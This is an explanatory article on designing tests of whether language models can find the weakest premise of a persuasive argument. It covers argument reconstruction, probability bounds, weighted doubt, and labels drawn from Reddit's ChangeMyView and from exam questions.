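# Testing whether language models can find the weakest premise of a persuasive argument

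## What the test asks a model to do

In this test, a language model reads a persuasive argument and must identify the premise that most deserves doubt. Many other tests score only whether the model accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones. A model is less likely to find the weakest premise by luck than to guess whether the whole argument is good, and knowing the weakest premise is more useful to a person deciding what to check next.

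Consider a town council that is thinking of replacing its fixed bus routes with minibuses that passengers book when they need them. A supporter of the change argues as follows:

- P1: Ridership on the town's fixed bus routes has fallen by a third.
- P2: It fell because the routes no longer go where people travel.
- P3: On-demand minibuses would carry the same passengers for less.
- P4: The council would keep funding them.
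- Conclusion: Minibuses would give the town a better service for its money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. In this test, a *premise* is any claim the argument relies on, whether or not the speaker states it. The bus argument has at least one unstated premise, that current passengers would be willing to book their journeys. An *inference* is a step from some claims to another, such as the step from P1–P4 to the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The bus argument is of a looser, everyday kind in which true premises only make the conclusion more likely, so its inference can fail even if all four premises are true.

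Suppose three models read this argument. One replies that it is unconvincing, and another that it oversimplifies a complex issue, overlooks local conditions and needs more evidence. The third replies that P3 is the weak point. It explains that a minibus that goes out on request carries only a few people at a time, so each passenger takes up more of a driver's paid hours, and that the supporter gives no figures to show that savings elsewhere make up for this.

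All three models reject the argument, so they give the same *verdict*, meaning a judgement of the argument as a whole. The complaint about complexity adds very little to that verdict, because it would apply equally well to a plan to close a library. Only the reply about drivers' hours contains a *location*, a claim about which premise or inference is at fault or most doubtful. The council can act on that reply by asking for the cost per passenger.

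A model can get one answer right and the other wrong. It might accept the bus argument and still name P3 as the most doubtful premise, just as a councillor might vote for the minibuses despite doubts about the cost. It might also reject the argument but blame P1, even though the town can confirm P1 from its ticket records.

The reply about drivers' hours is a short *critique*, a text that objects to an argument, and the model that wrote it is the *critic*. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a critique, an argument or an answer is good.

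### Three ways to attack an argument

An objection can attack an argument's conclusion (rebutting), one of its inferences (undercutting) or one of its premises (undermining). Prakken (2017) draws this distinction in *Argument*, a chapter on formal models of argumentation.

A critic rebuts the bus argument by giving a separate reason to think its conclusion is false. For example, a neighbouring town of the same size might have switched to minibuses and ended up paying more for longer waits. This could be excellent evidence against the plan, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the supporter's reasoning. The minibuses may have cost more than P3 suggests, or the neighbouring council may have cut their funding. Even if an argument is deductively valid, a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise is false, not which one.

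An undercutting critic grants the premises but denies that they support the conclusion. For example, the critic could accept that the minibuses would carry the same passengers for less, with secure funding, but argue that they might well not be better value if passengers had to book a day ahead and could not count on arriving on time. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. The same entry includes an example from Roderick Chisholm, whose ideas Pollock developed. An object that looks red gives us good reason to believe it is red, until we learn that all the light in the room is red. The object still looks red, and it may be red, but its appearance no longer supports the belief.

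The reply about drivers' hours undermines the argument because it gives a reason to doubt P3 itself. A critic could also undermine P2 by pointing out that fares rose sharply in the years when ridership fell. In *Argument Undermining*, a study of generating counter-arguments automatically, Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021) proposed that finding a weak premise is key to an effective reply, especially when an argument has many interlinked claims.

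The model has to give an undermining or an undercutting objection, since a rebuttal alone doesn't show where the argument is weak. Whether an objection undermines or undercuts depends partly on how someone writes the argument out. If the supporter added a fifth premise, that any service which carries the same passengers for less is better value, the complaint about booking a day ahead would undermine that premise instead of undercutting the inference. Authors also use these terms differently. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, uses a formal framework that counts an attack on a premise as a kind of rebuttal. The test's designers therefore have to list the premises and inferences and define their terms before anyone scores a reply.

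### Why a correct verdict is not enough

A model can reject every flawed argument by rejecting every argument, and at least one model has come close to doing so. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions and asked whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 8% of the sound ones.

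Without access to the correct final answer, the eight models flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average. They flagged the solution and also named the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions, so they gave the wrong location for more than half of those they flagged. Some of this gap may reflect uncertain labels, since the study's human and AI labellers chose the same step only 51% of the time when both named one. On the 19 flawed solutions where both sets of labels and the final decision agreed, the models still did both only 38% of the time.

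A model can reach a correct verdict without finding the fault by looking only at the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a checker would do if it ignored the reasoning and only compared each final answer with the correct one. It would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. This checker would not locate any errors, but none of the eight models scored as high when they read the solutions without being given the correct answer. Similarly, a model already inclined against on-demand minibuses could reject the bus argument without considering its premises.

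A model's belief about the conclusion can also lead it to blame a sound step. In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of the models sound solutions together with a wrong answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labellers had found no error. The test therefore needs an independent basis for judging whether the step a model names is the right one.

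*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in ordinary prose, an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to two critiques, the argument does not get from facts alone to a moral conclusion, but each critique locates the problem in a different premise.

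According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only describes what somebody believes, which is a factual matter whatever the belief is about. The other critique is correctly aimed at the second premise, which is in effect the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three expert raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the correct one 0.95, 1 and 1. A test that scored only verdicts would treat the two critiques as equally good. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. This was one of its largest errors in the dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

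A model may reject an argument for a reason that has nothing to do with the argument. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a sound version and a version that a changed value or assumption made physically impossible. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the 30 sound problems, and each time the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Its rejection of 10 of the 30 impossible problems therefore may not be a partial success.

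By contrast, the other 13 models named the flaw the researchers had planted in 275 of their 279 correct rejections. In this setting, a correct verdict was a good sign that the model had found the flaw, probably because the flaws were contradictions that a competent calculation would reveal. P3 of the bus argument is doubtful but doesn't contradict anything else in the argument. In such cases, there is less reason to expect that a model with the correct verdict has also found the weak premise.

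A model can also fail in the opposite way, by finding the fault but giving the wrong verdict. In the same study, three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they saw between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". The original prompt offered only "solved" and "cannot solve", and the wording of those options affects the verdicts. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. Three of the four also solved fewer of the sound problems.

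A model may point to the right place without being able to tell whether anything is wrong there. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and correct in the other. Random guessing gets both notes right about a quarter of the time, and 13 of the 15 fairly small models tested did worse than that. A common failure was to call both notes wrong. In most of these cases, the model had cited the faulty sentence as its evidence when it read the faulty note. The bus argument could also be paired with a version in which the supporter backs P3 with the results of a year-long trial. A model that still singles out P3 for the same reason is reacting to the kind of claim P3 is rather than to how well the supporter has defended it.

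Locating a fault also seems to be harder than fixing it. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in descriptions of research methods, such as a missing detail that anyone would need to carry out the method as intended. On real cases, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 67.5 out of 100 at judging whether a description was complete enough to use, and 9.6 at identifying the actual gap. The two scores use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. But when the researchers told the model what the gap was, in about 81% of cases it proposed a suitable way to fill it.

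Some tests of mathematical proofs already distinguish between rejecting a proof and finding its error. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports "binary accuracy", the share of proofs that a system correctly calls valid or invalid, separately from "exact accuracy", which also requires the system to identify the first wrong step in an invalid proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) is stricter, giving a model that rejects a proof a point only if it reports the same error as an automatic checker.

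### Who needs to know

The test is most directly useful to people who supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves. They may rely on a second model to review the first, and they need to know how far to trust its approval or rejection. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers studying such arrangements have mostly tested whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision, and have given "far less attention" to whether they find the real fault. A reviewer that rejects bad work for a bad reason may well accept other bad work to which that reason doesn't apply.

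Work that reaches an acceptable result through faulty reasoning is a particular problem. In one of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, a model had to say whether a certain property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about a different property. A supervisor who checked only the answer would have missed the error. The researchers found only two such cases among the 237 solutions, but these were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

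The other group consists of people who use models to think through contested questions. Cooper and colleagues are interested in what they call conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will or which moral theory is best, which have no answer key and no agreed method for settling them. They think people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they cannot agree on its conclusion. If so, it is more useful for a model to show the user where an argument is weak than to give a verdict on the question. A person who asks a model whether free will exists cannot check a yes or a no, but if the model replies that a certain premise assumes what it is meant to prove, the person can reread that premise and check whether it does.

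No standard benchmark measures exactly how well a model can find the weakest premise of a persuasive argument. *ArgBench* (2026) includes tasks in ranking and rating arguments, *FLAWS* (2025) covers errors in scientific papers, and in tests on proofs or physics solutions the model usually has to find the first false step, which may have little bearing on the conclusion. The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of test that measure similar abilities.

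## Laying out the argument and defining its weakest link

Test designers need a list of an argument's premises to check whether a model has named the right one, but real arguments rarely come with such a list. The supporter of the minibuses might have written a letter to the local paper, with a story about an empty bus, a sarcastic remark about the council, and P3 spread over two paragraphs. Turning such a text into premises and a conclusion is called *argument reconstruction*.

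### From a text to a list of premises

Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation* (2016), describe four operations for laying out an argument. The analyst deletes whatever does not contribute to the argument, rewrites unclear statements as sentences that make sense on their own, puts the premises and conclusion in a standard order, and adds what is missing. They advise looking for the conclusion first and then for the premises. Words such as "therefore" and "because" are useful hints, but a sentence is a premise because of its role in the argument. The analyst has to decide, for example, whether the story about the empty bus is evidence for P1 or just decoration.

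Adding an unstated premise or conclusion is harder. Philosophers call an argument that lacks one an *enthymeme*. According to Brun and Betz, the analyst must balance accuracy, which means staying close to the author's words and their context, against charity, which means preferring a reading on which the argument is a good one. They suggest starting with the "logical minimum", a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Adding it makes any argument valid, but in the bus argument it gives the council nothing to investigate.

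A more useful addition states what the step to the conclusion depends on:

- P5 (unstated): No other effect of the change, such as longer waits or having to book a day ahead, outweighs the saving.

The other unstated premise is that current passengers would be willing to book. It belongs under P3, because minibuses cannot carry the same passengers if those passengers refuse to book.

Brun and Betz prefer a general premise for a similar reason in an example from the economist John Harsanyi. A New Yorker must choose between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. Under the maximin principle, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, the New Yorker must take the dull job. A premise about these two jobs alone would be enough to make the argument valid. Brun and Betz instead add a general statement of the principle, which is a more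 plausible belief for a defender of maximin.

Different analysts can therefore produce different lists from the same text, and Brun and Betz accept that several may be defensible. *The Problem of Missing Premises* points out that people who readily add premises but are reluctant to add conclusions will find few fallacies in everyday arguments, while people with the opposite habits will find many.

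Adding P5 also turns the complaint about booking a day ahead from an undercutting objection into an undermining one. A note in *Analysing Practical Argumentation* recommends adding a general premise that critics can attack instead of relying on a controversial kind of inference. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators do the same with political texts, adding missing factual premises as well as "if–then" premises based on common patterns of argument. Because an analyst can make even a terrible argument valid this way, the paper treats validity only as a "mechanical completeness check".

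### How well models lay out arguments

Models can also do this work, with a program to check the logic. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system in which a language model first looks for fallacies and then writes a list of premises and a conclusion. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any premise that no proof uses. The model translates the result back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the list fails a check, the model tries again.

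The researchers ran this system on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers, earlier datasets and language models. The average argument had about 270 words and eight premises, and about 41% of the premises were unstated. The unstated share was 52% in the 2010 edition of a debating handbook, whose arguments are short, and 38% in the non-fallacious arguments that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote for the study. A test that considers only stated premises would miss much of a typical argument. A test built from model-written arguments would probably contain fewer hidden premises than one built from people's arguments.

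Without the system, models often failed to produce a valid reconstruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one for 61% of arguments and GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, for 81%. The system reached 100%, as expected, since it keeps revising until the reconstruction passes the solver's check. Its advantage in faithfulness to the original text was much smaller. Excluding ties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred GPT-5.2's reconstruction to the system's in 49% of comparisons. An older system that also reached 100% validity won only 21% of such comparisons. The system itself ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model was judging its own work, but its preferences matched human judgements 89.5% of the time.

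Ryu and colleagues then tested whether practice at reconstruction makes a model better at related tasks. They trained two small base models on the reconstructions, leaving out the fallacious arguments, and then on each of seven tasks, such as judging the quality of arguments and answering legal questions. Both models did better on all seven tasks than they did without the reconstruction training. Some gains were large, such as the smaller model's rise from 47 to 59 out of 100 on the legal task. On picking the correct unstated premise of an argument, the task closest to this subject, the smaller model rose from 87% to 91%. Results were more mixed for models that had already learned to follow instructions, one of which fell from 65 to 62 on the legal task. None of the seven tasks tests whether a model can find the weakest premise, so this is indirect evidence that listing premises helps a model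 to assess them.

A different way to test the skill is to remove part of an argument that somebody has already mapped. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for their Argument Reasoning Tasks dataset. They started from seven collections of texts in which annotators had marked which statements support which, took out one or two statements, and asked models to choose the missing ones from a set of options. The 112,212 questions cover sixteen tasks and four structures:

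- In a *serial* argument, a premise supports an intermediate conclusion, which supports a further one.
- In a *linked* argument, premises support the conclusion only in combination.
- In a *convergent* argument, each premise supports the conclusion independently.
- In a *divergent* argument, one premise supports several conclusions.

On transcripts of *Question Time*, a British political discussion programme, GPT-4o scored 54 out of 100 on serial arguments, 53 on linked, 47 on convergent and 42 on divergent ones, against the researchers' figure of 20 for random guessing. On serial arguments in scientific papers, the same model scored 90. The researchers attribute the higher score to the wrong options, which they drew at random from texts with an average of 324 marked statements, so many were about something else. A test of the weakest premise could become too easy in the same way if only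 one of the listed premises was related to the conclusion.

When GPT-4o had to write the missing statement itself, it scored 26 on a sample of 95 questions, mostly because it copied or combined statements already in the text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. With any model, the method has the advantage that the researchers know the answer, because they removed a statement the author had made. They have no such answer for premises like P5, which the author never wrote down.

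More recent models still had trouble with a benchmark of moral arguments, although much of the trouble came from the benchmark's format. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models received either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and had to supply the other. The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's claims that match the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the model recovers. It runs from 0 to 1, and the models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Every model scored higher at recovering premises than conclusions, by 0.08 on average.

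Telling the models how many premises to look for raised their scores, from 0.51 to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.49 to 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models had also lost points when they split a reference claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, because the automatic judge accepted neither half as a match. When the researchers withheld the source passage and asked for the conclusion, scores barely fell and often rose, so the models were probably remembering these well-known arguments from their training.

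The reference answers are uncertain. A single model generated all of them, one person reviewed them, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kierans and colleagues also have no human scores for comparison.

These results suggest that a test of the weakest premise should not also make models reconstruct the argument. If a model named the wrong premise, the designers would not know whether it had misjudged the premises or just divided up the text differently. They can avoid this by numbering the stated premises. Numbering the unstated premise, P5, would reveal that the argument depends on it, so a test that includes unstated premises could instead let the model answer "something the argument leaves unsaid" and ask it to say what.

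### From the premises' probabilities to the conclusion's

Suppose the designers list the premises and give P1 a probability of 0.95, P2 0.60, P3 0.75 and P4 0.90. These figures are invented, and they can mean two things.

On the first reading, each figure is conditional on the earlier premises. The 0.90 for P4 is then the probability that the council would keep funding the minibuses *if* ridership has fallen by a third, the routes are to blame and the minibuses are cheaper. The probability that all four premises are true is the product:

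0.95 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.385

The product, 0.385, is the probability that all four premises are true, which is different from the probability that the conclusion is true. All four premises could be true and the minibuses could still be worse value because people hate booking. Or P2 could be false, because high fares drove passengers away, and the minibuses could be better value anyway. To get the probability of the conclusion, the designers also need to estimate how probable it is if all four premises are true and how probable it is if at least one is false. If these figures are 0.70 and 0.30, the conclusion has a probability of 0.385 × 0.70 + 0.615 × 0.30, or about 0.45. If the second figure is 0.10 instead, the result is about 0.33. A model that reports the product as its confidence in the conclusion has therefore made a mistake, and its answer would be too low in the first case and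 too high in the second.

On the second reading, each figure is the probability of that premise regardless of whether the others are true. The product is then correct only if the premises are independent, and they may well be dependent. Without assuming independence, the figures give only a range. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways things could be. P1 is false in 5 of them, P2 in 40, P3 in 25 and P4 in 10.

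- At best, the failures overlap completely, so P1, P3 and P4 are false only in cases where P2 is false too. All four premises are then true in the other 60 cases.
- At worst, the failures never overlap. At least one premise is then false in 5 + 40 + 25 + 10 = 80 cases, and all four are true in only 20.

So the probability that all four are true is between 0.20 and 0.60. The upper limit is the probability of the least probable premise, and the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the premises' chances of being false.

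A question to a model must specify whether it asks for the probability of P4 given P3 or the overall probability of P4. Suppose the council would keep funding the minibuses with probability 0.90 if they saved money, but only 0.40 if they did not. With P3 at 0.75, the overall probability of P4 is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.775. Two models could therefore agree completely about the council even if one answers 0.90 and the other 0.775. Testing whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with each other requires separate experiments.

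The worst case also limits how uncertain a conclusion can be, a result associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The conclusion's uncertainty therefore cannot exceed that sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established this in 1966. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), emphasise that the premises need not be independent.

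They also show that if the argument needs every premise, the conclusion can be as uncertain as this limit allows. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.90, their uncertainties add up to 1, so a valid argument that needs all ten doesn't guarantee its conclusion any probability above zero. With eight premises, the average for the reconstructions in Ryu and colleagues' collection, the guaranteed probability would be only 0.20 even if each premise had a probability of 0.90.

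Adams's result does not apply to P1–P4, because they do not make the conclusion certain. Adding P5 makes the argument valid, or close enough. If P5 has a probability of 0.70, the uncertainties add up to 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. This is more than 1, so the lower limit on the probability that all the premises are true falls from 0.20 to zero, while the upper limit stays at 0.60. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, discuss a related effect, in which arguments with more premises give wider ranges for the probability of the conclusion. If 0.70 is instead the probability of P5 given P1–P4, the probability that all five premises are true is 0.385 × 0.70, or about 0.27, and the conclusion is at least that probable.

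Adding premises does not always weaken an argument. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Each answer is very probably right, but the conclusion that *exactly* 629 are Democrats is unsafe because it depends on all of them. The conclusion that *at least 600* are Democrats can still hold if some answers are wrong, and no single answer is essential to it.

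Adams's refined result accounts for this by giving each premise a weight, its "degree of essentialness". An essential premise has a weight of 1. If the argument needs at least one of two premises, each has a weight of 1/2, and a premise it never needs has a weight of 0. The conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the *weighted* sum of the premises' uncertainties. In the bus argument, one could say that the conclusion follows from P3, P4 and P5 alone. P1 and P2 would then have a weight of 0, the remaining uncertainties would add up to 0.65, and the conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.35. The guaranteed minimum is zero only if the argument is conjunctive, meaning that it needs all five premises to be true.

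### Weighing a doubt by what depends on it

Degree of essentialness is too crude for everyday arguments, because it depends only on whether the conclusion still follows logically. Even if P1 is not logically necessary, the conclusion would have less support without it. If ridership had not fallen, the present buses would be fuller and there would be less reason to believe that minibuses could do the job at lower cost. *Centrality* accounts for this by measuring the share of support the conclusion loses if a given premise is false, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Cooper and colleagues use centrality in their rubric for rating critiques.

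Multiplying the probability that a premise is false by its centrality gives its *weighted doubt*. For the bus argument, the figures are:

| Premise | Probability | Probability false | Centrality | Weighted doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: ridership fell by a third | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| P2: the routes are the reason | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P3: minibuses cost less | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
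| P4: the council keeps funding them | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| P5 (unstated): nothing outweighs the saving | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

P2 is the least probable premise, but its centrality is only 0.50 because minibuses could still be better value if P2 is false and passengers left because of high fares. P3 is more probable, but the case for the minibuses is mostly about cost and would be nearly worthless without P3. P3 has the most weighted doubt of the four stated premises. P5, which is unstated, has even more weighted doubt. If some other effect outweighs the saving, the conclusion is false.

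The weakest link could thus be P2, P3 or P5, depending on whether the designers go by probability alone and whether they count unstated premises. A model that answers "P2" may have judged all the probabilities correctly but answered a different question from the one the designers intended. The instructions should therefore define the weakest link, for example as the premise whose chance of being false most reduces the support for the conclusion.

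Weighted doubts are useful for comparing premises, but their sum is not the probability that the conclusion is false. Two premises can fail together, and part of P1's centrality comes from its effect on P3, so the sum would count some doubts twice.

They also depend on how finely the analyst divides the argument. P3 contains two claims, that the minibuses would carry the same passengers and that they would do it for less. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.90 and the second, given the first, about 0.83, so that together they still come to 0.75. If each claim keeps P3's centrality of 0.95, their weighted doubts are about 0.095 and 0.16. Both are below P2's 0.20, so P2 now has the most weighted doubt of the stated premises, although the analyst's confidence in P2 and P3 is unchanged. Designers can reduce this problem by splitting a premise only where someone could reasonably accept one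 half and reject the other, and by applying that rule to the whole list. They should also settle the list before they assign any figures.

### Weakest-link and last-link rules

Researchers in formal argumentation use the term "weakest link" more narrowly. They use a ranking of premises and rules of inference by reliability to decide which of two conflicting arguments wins. Under the *weakest-link* rule, they compare the least reliable elements anywhere in the two arguments. Under the *last-link* rule, they compare only the last uncertain inferences before the conclusions, or the premises if neither argument contains an uncertain inference.

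Two standard examples have the same form but seem to call for different rules for comparing arguments. In the first, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may turn away people who misbehave, but it may not turn away professors. Suppose the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the least reliable of the three, and the rule about turning away people who misbehave is the most reliable. Under the last-link rule, which compares only the two rules about access, the library may turn the professor away. Under the weakest-link rule, it may not, because the case for turning the professor away depends on the less reliable rule about snoring. Some researchers favour the last-link rule here because the real conflict is between the two rules about access.

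In the second example, a person was born in Scotland, so they are probably Scottish and therefore probably like whisky. But they are also a fitness enthusiast, so they probably don't. The premises and rules are ranked as in the first example, but the weakest-link rule now seems better because the question is one of fact, and doubt about whether the person is Scottish is also doubt about whether they like whisky.

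The bus argument is mostly about facts, so the second example is the better guide. P2 is the least reliable element if the ranking follows the probabilities in the table. The last-link rule instead picks out the step from P1–P4 to the conclusion, which is the step that the complaint about booking a day ahead challenges. If the analyst adds P5 and treats that step as valid, the last-link rule has no uncertain inference left to pick out.

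Neither rule accounts for centrality, because both were designed to settle conflicts between arguments, which requires only a ranking. This makes them a poor basis for labels in this test. The weakest-link rule would select P2 even if the conclusion barely depended on it, and the last-link rule could miss a badly mistaken premise early in a chain of reasoning.

### When one label is too few

One objection to this approach is that labeling a single premise as the weakest is falsely precise. The objection is most convincing for convergent arguments. Suppose the supporter argues that minibuses would cost less, help people who cannot walk to a bus stop, and cut traffic. Each claim is a reason for the change even if the other two are false, so each has fairly low centrality. The argument may have no weak point in the sense that matters here, just one reason that is slightly worse than the others.

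Ties can also occur when an argument has a clear logical structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are p, q, r and s, and the conclusion is that p is true and so is at least one of q and r. The uncertainties are 1/11 for p, 2/11 each for q and r, and 4/11 for s. Although s is the most doubtful premise, it has a weight of 0 because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conclusion always requires p, which has a weight of 1, but only one of q and r, which have a weight of 1/2 each. Multiplying uncertainty by weight gives 1/11 for each of p, q and r, so no single premise is the weakest.

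Near ties are probably more common, since centralities are rough judgements. Two careful raters could easily differ by 0.10 on a centrality or 0.07 on a probability. In the bus argument, raising P2's centrality from 0.50 to 0.60 would give it a weighted doubt of 0.24, just above P3's 0.2375. If P2's centrality stayed at 0.50 but P5's probability rose from 0.70 to 0.77, P5's weighted doubt would fall to 0.23, and P3 would be the weakest link again.

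The objection is a good reason not to require a single answer for every argument, and a test can work without that requirement. The designers could ask for a ranking, and a model that puts P5 first, P3 second and P2 third would do well even if the raters would swap the last two. They could also accept any premise whose weighted doubt is close to the highest, but they would have to allow for luck, because a model that picks one of five premises at random is right 20% of the time if one answer counts as correct and 40% if two do. For a convergent argument, they could ask for the weakest point of each line of support separately.

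Some comparisons are clear enough for a strict label. For P1 to have more weighted doubt than P3, its probability would have to fall from 0.95 to below 0.67, with the other figures unchanged. A model that names P1 as the weakest link is therefore wrong under any reasonable adjustment of the figures, unless it has evidence about the ticket records that the designers lack.

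## Taking labels from readers' objections and exam questions

The table for the bus argument uses invented figures. To test a model on real arguments, designers need labels from an independent source, and collecting new judgements of every premise is slow. Two large sources already exist: online discussions, where readers quote and dispute particular sentences, and law-school admission exams, where professional question writers ask about the assumptions and weak points of short arguments.

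### Labels from ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change their minds. If a comment succeeds, the poster replies with a delta symbol (Δ). Commenters often quote the sentence they are disputing, so the forum records which sentences readers chose to attack.

In *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) turned this record into labels. They collected posts from 2014 to 2019 and counted a sentence as attacked if a comment quoted it, either with Reddit's quotation symbol or by repeating at least four of its content words in one sentence. If the comment or the discussion below it won a delta, they counted the attack as successful, unless the comment had quoted more than three sentences. In 500 comments they checked, commenters simply agreed with only 0.4% of the sentences they quoted.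 They also tried labelling attacked sentences by hand where there were no quotes, but a student took about two and a half minutes per comment, and the results depended too much on who did the marking.

The researchers then looked for features shared by the sentences that commenters attacked. The odds of an attack are the probability that a sentence is attacked divided by the probability that it isn't, and a feature's odds ratio is the factor by which those odds differ when the feature is present. "Why" and "how" questions had an odds ratio of 1.77, negative sentences 1.34, hypotheticals 1.29 and statements about what people should do 1.26. Commenters were less likely to attack personal stories (0.70), sentences that cited a source (0.53) and forum messages such as thanks (0.16).

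The features associated with successful attacks differed from those associated with being attacked. Among attacked sentences, a negative tone made no difference to the odds of a delta (odds ratio 1.00). The odds ratio was 1.17 for citations, which commenters tended to avoid, and 1.32 for definitions. Commenters therefore seem to be drawn to some sentences that are no better to attack than others, and to overlook some that are better targets.

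Jo and colleagues also trained BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, to rank the sentences of a post by how likely they were to draw an attack. For comparison, three undergraduates each read 100 posts and picked the three sentences they would attack, in order. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Top sentence drew an attack (P@1) | At least one of the top three did (A@3) | Top sentence drew a successful attack |
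|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 35.9 | 66.0 | 18.9 |
| Longest sentence first | 42.9 | 73.7 | 22.3 |
| BERT | 49.6 | 77.8 | 28.3 |
| Undergraduates | 51.7 | 80.1 | 27.8 |

P@1, or precision at 1, is the share of posts for which a commenter attacked the top-ranked sentence. A@3 is the share for which a commenter attacked at least one of the top three sentences.

Random order scores so well because most posts have several right answers. The test set for the first two columns contains only posts with at least one attacked sentence, and commenters attacked 40,354 of its 134,375 sentences (30%, or nearly five per post). The random P@1 is somewhat higher than 30%, probably because it gives every post equal weight and short posts have a larger share of attacked sentences. With three tries at 30% each, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

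Ranking sentences by length alone gives about half of BERT's improvement over random order. A long sentence contains more to dispute, but it is also more likely to share four words with a comment by accident, so the labelling rule may favour long sentences. BERT could also gain by learning that commenters rarely attack thanks and notes about edits, which requires no judgement about premises.

Jo and colleagues call the undergraduates significantly better than BERT at predicting attacks, but the undergraduates' lead of about two points is no larger than the uncertainty in their score. The two were about equal at predicting successful attacks. More importantly, people who had read the posts picked an attacked sentence first only about half the time. A current model with the same score might be poor at finding weak premises, or it might be good at it and disagree with the commenters.

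### Ranking premises by how attackable they are

Alshomary and colleagues used the same posts to train a model to rank premises. They treated the title of a post as its conclusion and every sentence in the body as a premise. The earlier classifier had scored each sentence on its own, so it could not take into account how much the conclusion depended on it. The new model, also based on BERT, reads each premise together with the conclusion and gives it a score, *s*. Training then minimises this quantity for each post:

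loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

Here yᵢ is 1 if a commenter attacked premise *i* and 0 otherwise. The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the post, so the loss falls as the attacked premises' shares grow. If P3 were the only attacked premise in the bus argument, raising its share from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce the loss from about 0.69 to 0.11.

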